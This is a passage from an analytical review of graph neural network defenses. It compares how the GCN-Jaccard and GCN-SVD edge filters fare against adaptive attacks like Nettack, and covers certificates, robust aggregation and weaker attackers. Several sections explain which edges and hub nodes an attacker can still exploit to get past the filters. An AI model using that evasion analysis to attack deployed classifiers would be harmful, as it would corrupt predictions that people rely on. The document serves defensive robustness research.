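In the local experiments, Nettack became much stronger when it was given information about which edges the filters would remove. Giving it the weights of the defended model instead of those of a surrogate rarely made it stronger. To avoid GCN-Jaccard at threshold 0, an attacker only needs the papers' words and the filter's published rule. Avoiding GCN-SVD requires enough of the graph to estimate which papers dominate its leading components, though a list of the best-connected papers may be a good first guess.

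The results are also only upper bounds on robustness. Mujkanovic and colleagues think their bound for the plain GCN is probably the tightest, because many researchers have developed attacks specifically for it. The filters may therefore compare even less favourably with the plain GCN than they did in these experiments.

At least one later defense paper, by Li and colleagues, accepts the main finding. Its second author has the same name as the first author of the GCN-Jaccard paper. Li and colleagues write that attackers can easily adapt to defenses of this kind, and they attribute the weakness to GCN-Jaccard comparing only direct neighbours. In their example, an attacker who wants to change the prediction for paper A links A's neighbour B to a third paper, C. GCN-Jaccard compares B with C and deletes the link if they share no words. But it never compares A with C, although C's words reach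 A in the second averaging step.

To fix this, they also tried separating dissimilar papers that are two citations apart, which improved accuracy on Citeseer. Extending the comparison further quickly affects too many papers. On Cora, at a threshold of 0.01, they count 548 dissimilar pairs among direct neighbours and 44,799 among papers three citations apart. Talos instead ranks each edge by how much it contributes to links between dissimilar papers across the whole graph. It did better than GCN-Jaccard in most of their tests, but all the tests used fixed attacks.

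## Which attackers the filters rule out, and which they only recognise

A defense rules out an attacker if it blocks every harmful change the attacker is allowed to make. It only recognises an attack algorithm if it blocks the changes that algorithm chooses but would let through other harmful changes available to the same attacker. The adaptive attacks showed that both filters let harmful changes through. Counting those changes gives an idea of how hard they are to find, and so of which weaker attackers a filter might still stop.

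### The pairs of papers that GCN-Jaccard leaves open

The largest component of Cora has 2,485 papers, which form about 3.09 million pairs. Citations join 5,069 of these pairs, so an attacker can choose from about 3.08 million new edges. If each paper has 18 words and all words are equally common, as assumed earlier, about a fifth of these edges (some 620,000) pass the filter at a threshold of 0.

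More pairs pass the filter when some words are more common than others. If a tenth of the vocabulary supplies half of the words in every paper, the average number of words a pair shares rises from 0.23 to 0.63, and 47% of pairs pass.

| Threshold | Shared words needed (18-word papers) | Open pairs, words equally common | Open pairs, a tenth of words supply half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 620,000 | 1,400,000 |
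| 0.03 | 2 | 68,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 300 | 12,000 |

If all words were equally common, a threshold of 0.1 would leave hardly more open pairs than the 253 changes in a 5% budget, which would come close to ruling out added edges. But with uneven word frequencies, the attacker still has 12,000 open pairs. By the earlier rough estimate, this threshold also deletes 43% of the genuine citations.

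These counts are only accurate to an order of magnitude. In their work on Talos, Li and colleagues found 548 dissimilar linked pairs on Cora. If they counted each citation once, that is about 11% of the citations in the largest component, whereas the rough model of genuine citations predicted 1.8%. Real papers evidently vary much more than those in the models. A short program could compute the exact number of open pairs, but Wu and colleagues don't report it.

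Some of the open pairs are harmless because both papers are on the same topic. If Cora's seven topics were equally large, about 530,000 of the 620,000 open pairs would join different topics. The true figure is probably lower, since papers on different topics tend to share fewer words. But even if only one open pair in a hundred were useful to an attacker, there would be 6,200 to choose from, with a budget of 253. By this test, GCN-Jaccard at a threshold of 0 only recognises a pattern in existing attacks. It shortens the attacker's very long list of possible pairs by a factor of two to five.

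### The hubs that GCN-SVD leaves open

Entezari and colleagues did try to address a threat model. Their √n argument covers any attacker who changes up to d + 2 edges at a single paper, whichever edges they choose. If the argument were correct, it would rule out these attackers for all but the best-connected targets. It fails because an attack's singular values don't stay separate from the graph's.

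The scores from the adaptive attack still limit how many edges are useful. An ordinary target has a diagonal entry close to 0 in the projection matrix P, so its new neighbour needs an entry of at least 0.4 for the edge to reach the brute-force attack's cut-off of 0.2. The diagonal entries add up to the rank, so at most 125 papers can reach 0.4 at rank 50, and at most 25 at rank 10.

By this measure, GCN-SVD restricts a local attacker more than GCN-Jaccard, which leaves about 500 possible neighbours per target even with equally common words. But a local attacker rarely needs more than ten edges and can use the same hubs against every ordinary target. The results at rank 50 show that enough of those hubs do damage. It is unclear whether this is also true at rank 10, because the ceiling of 25 is low, some of these hubs will be on the target's own topic, and Mujkanovic and colleagues tested only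 the higher rank.

### What harmful edges have in common

The filters would be on firmer ground if every harmful change had to leave a trace that they could detect. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, prove a result of this kind for homophily. They consider a target paper in a simplified setting:

- Each paper's features are determined by its topic y, as $x_v = p\cdot\mathrm{onehot}(y_v) + \frac{1-p}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\cdot\mathbf{1}$. The one-hot vector has a 1 for the paper's topic and 0 for all others, and |𝒴| is the number of topics.
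- Every paper has the same share h of neighbours on its own topic, and the rest are spread evenly over the other topics.
- The model averages twice over each paper and its neighbours, without ReLU, and has seen at least one labelled paper per topic.
- The attacker makes one change after training, and the other paper involved was correctly classified beforehand.

If the graph is homophilous, with homophily h above the 1/|𝒴| expected from random links, a change raises the attacker's loss only when it lowers homophily, either by linking the target to a node on another topic or by cutting its link to a node on the same topic. A change at the target itself does more damage than one further away.

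An example with a single averaging step shows why. The graph has three topics, and the target has ten neighbours, eight on its own topic and one on each of the others. Counting the target itself, its own topic makes up 9/11 of the average and each other topic 1/11, so its own topic leads each of them by 0.73. Adding a neighbour from a wrong topic cuts the lead over that topic to 9/12 − 2/12 = 0.58. Adding a neighbour from the target's own topic raises the lead to 0.75, and deleting a neighbour from that topic lowers it to 0.70.

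The result also holds outside the simplified setting. Zhu, Jin and colleagues let Nettack make one change per target on real graphs and examined the 150 successful changes on Cora, 153 on Pubmed and 121 on Citeseer. All of them lowered homophily, and all but one were additions.

But the theorem is about topics, while GCN-Jaccard compares words. The two agree in the simplified setting with p = 1, where papers on different topics have no features in common. A threshold of 0 would then delete every edge between topics, and the attacker could only delete citations. Real papers on different topics often share words, so an edge between them can lower homophily, do all the damage the theorem describes, and still pass the filter. A defender can't compare topics directly, because the model is supposed to predict most of them.

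The theorem assumes that every paper has the same share of neighbours on its own topic, so it also leaves out attacks that link the target to a paper on the same topic whose neighbours are mostly on other topics. Real graphs contain such papers, although few of the edges that the adaptive attacks found joined papers on the same topic.

On graphs with little homophily, a difference in class is no longer a reliable sign that an attacker added an edge. FB100, a graph of Facebook users in two classes, has a homophily of 0.531. Only half of Nettack's 112 successful changes there joined nodes of different classes, though all of them joined nodes that a GCN had assigned to different classes. A second theorem covers graphs where the homophily h is below 1/|𝒴|, where |𝒴| is the number of classes. If there are five classes, the target has ten neighbours and the other node has twenty, an attacker gains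 by joining the target to a node of its own class when h is below about 0.08. A filter that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes would tend to keep that edge.

### What can be certified

Attacks can only show that a model is weak, so researchers also calculate certificates, which are guarantees that hold for any attack within a given budget. Randomized smoothing, which works for any model, takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on many randomly altered copies of the graph. If the majority is large enough, researchers can prove, with high probability, that no attacker who adds up to r_a edges and deletes up to r_d can change the outcome of the vote.

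In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) calculated such certificates for both filters. They set GCN-Jaccard's threshold to 0.01 and GCN-SVD's rank to 50. For each budget, they measured the share of papers whose prediction is both correct and certified, then added up the shares for all nonzero budgets, so a higher sum is better.

| Graph | Model | Additions only | Deletions only | Both | Clean accuracy without smoothing |
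|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | Plain GCN | 0.21 | 4.42 | 1.84 | 82.3% |
| Cora ML | GCN-Jaccard | 0.01 | 4.39 | 0.86 | 77.5% |
| Cora ML | GCN-SVD | 0.08 | 2.39 | 0.84 | 77.2% |
| Citeseer | Plain GCN | 0.11 | 3.88 | 1.24 | 71.0% |
| Citeseer | GCN-Jaccard | 0.04 | 3.96 | 1.42 | 71.1% |
| Citeseer | GCN-SVD | 0.00 | 2.12 | 0.52 | 63.9% |

The column for additions matters most, because attackers mostly add edges. A sum of 0.01 means that at most 1% of papers have a certificate against even one added edge. The plain GCN also scores poorly on additions, but both filters score worse on both graphs. GCN-Jaccard beats the plain GCN only on Citeseer, by a small margin, when the attacker may delete edges as well as add them.

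A missing certificate doesn't prove that an attack exists. The certificates also apply to the majority vote, a different classifier from the filtered GCN a defender would normally use. GCN-Jaccard's poor result is surprising because the filter should delete most of the random edges in the altered copies. Perhaps the filter ran only before training, so dissimilar neighbours first appeared in the model's input when smoothing added them. If so, we can infer little from the figures about a version that filters every copy. Either way, they provide no evidence that the filters rule out a class of attackers.

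Geisler and colleagues conclude that defenses designed for specific attacks can't serve as general ones. Their defense makes no assumption about what false neighbours look like. It replaces the GCN's average with the Soft Medoid, which gives more weight to inputs close to the others. They prove that no attack can push this aggregate arbitrarily far as long as false neighbours carry less than half the total weight.

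That condition applies to the attacker whatever algorithm they use, but the guarantee is modest. A bounded error can still be large enough to flip a prediction, and a paper with one neighbour has only two genuine inputs, itself included, so two false neighbours of equal weight reach the limit. Geisler and colleagues therefore combine the Soft Medoid with a method that gives each paper more neighbours. Their most robust version scored 0.66 for additions on Cora ML, three times the plain GCN's score, with a clean accuracy of 77.0%.

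Certificates and adaptive attacks both provide evidence that the Soft Median, a related defense, improves robustness. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) reports a certificate score of 5.7 for the Soft Median on Cora ML with additions and deletions combined, against 1.84 for the plain GCN. It was also one of the two defenses that kept an advantage in some settings when Mujkanovic and colleagues attacked them adaptively.

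### The precedent from image recognition

Filtering out an attack's traces was already familiar in image recognition, and Entezari and colleagues cite two examples. Das and colleagues (2018) used JPEG compression because they reasoned that attackers hide their changes in an image's high frequencies, which people hardly notice and compression largely destroys. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2017) used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, much as GCN-SVD keeps the largest singular values.

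The case for JPEG compression as a defense rests on attackers having to keep the changed image looking the same to a person. Entezari and colleagues acknowledge that graphs have no such intuitive standard and use the degree distribution instead. Their defense therefore addresses a threat model only if the limit on changing the degree distribution also confines attackers' changes to the small singular values, and that claim about unnoticeable attacks is disputed.

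Defenses against image attacks also had a poor record once researchers adapted their attacks. Mujkanovic and colleagues recall that Carlini and Wagner (2017) circumvented ten methods for detecting attacked images. Shortly afterwards, Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defenses they studied. Those seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They made the gradients useless for finding harmful changes but didn't remove the changes. GCN-SVD has a similar effect because gradients through the singular value decomposition are unstable, so a gradient attack may fail against it only because the attack couldn't find the harmful changes that exist.

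These results came out before either graph filter, so it was already known in image recognition that fixed attacks are a weak test. They don't prove the same for graphs, where an attacker has to change whole edges and can't make tiny adjustments to every input.

### Attackers with less knowledge or fewer options

The best practical argument for the filters is that many attackers are less capable than the ones in these tests. A filter that takes seconds to run could be worthwhile if it stops people who download an existing attack and use it unchanged.

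Zhu, Jin and colleagues tested GCN-SVD, but not GCN-Jaccard, against such an attacker. They gave Nettack the training labels but not the trained model, and allowed it to change as many edges as the target had neighbours. They chose 60 targets at random in each of three rounds and retrained every model after the attack. The table gives the share of targets classified correctly.

| Model | Cora, clean | Cora, attacked | Citeseer, clean | Citeseer, attacked |
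|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 82.8% | 18.3% | 72.8% | 20.6% |
| GCN-SVD | 75.6% | 53.3% | 59.4% | 28.9% |
| GraphSAGE-SVD | 77.2% | 71.7% | 70.0% | 67.8% |
| Perceptron | 64.4% | 64.4% | 70.6% | 70.6% |

GCN-SVD helps a great deal on Cora and a little on Citeseer, but on both datasets the perceptron classified more of the attacked papers correctly than GCN-SVD did. However, switching to a perceptron lowers accuracy across all papers, including those nobody attacks, so the better choice depends on how many papers are targets.

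On Cora, if attackers target fewer than about 17% of papers, the plain GCN has a higher average accuracy than GCN-SVD and the perceptron. Between 17% and 50%, GCN-SVD does best, and above 50% the perceptron does. On Citeseer, GCN-SVD is never the best of the three, since it is less accurate than the perceptron even without an attack. This calculation weights all papers equally and assumes that attacks on different targets don't interfere with one another. A defender who cares mainly about the likely targets would switch from the plain GCN when a smaller share of papers is attacked.

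The low-rank filter works much better in GraphSAGE-SVD. GraphSAGE keeps a paper's own words separate from the average over its neighbours, so false neighbours can't dilute them. Zhu, Jin and colleagues prove, in the same simplified setting as before, that giving a paper's own features more weight reduces the damage from a harmful edge. On Cora, GraphSAGE-SVD was more accurate than the perceptron even under attack. Someone who wants a low-rank defense that takes little computation, for use against unsophisticated attackers, would do better to change the classifier as well.

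An attacker may also have little choice of neighbours. Suppose they control ten existing papers, whose words they can't change, and can link each to the target. If all words were equally common, GCN-Jaccard at a threshold of 0 would leave two of the ten links on average, and the chance of three or more surviving would be about one in three. If a tenth of the vocabulary supplies half of the words, that chance rises to 92%. The filter's value against this attacker depends on how many words unrelated papers in the graph share, which a defender can measure beforehand. GCN-SVD should weaken most of the ten links if none of the papers is a hub.

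Experiments on such attackers are scarce. The closest established case is the influence attack through the target's neighbours, which Entezari and colleagues left out because direct attacks are stronger. That is sensible for a stress test, but their results don't show how much the filter helps against an attacker with limited access.

Control over features is harder to rule out. Word overlap is better evidence of a genuine link if the attacker can't write the words, but Wu and colleagues motivate their work with a malicious user who may edit his own profile as well as connect to others. Attackers also choose the text of fake accounts and fake papers. An attacker without control over features could be someone who can insert links between existing items, for example by tampering with a citation database.

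Wu and colleagues also argue that an attack that succeeds only narrowly might still be caught, because they expect people to check low-confidence predictions. Their experiment didn't include any such checks, so it doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would catch.
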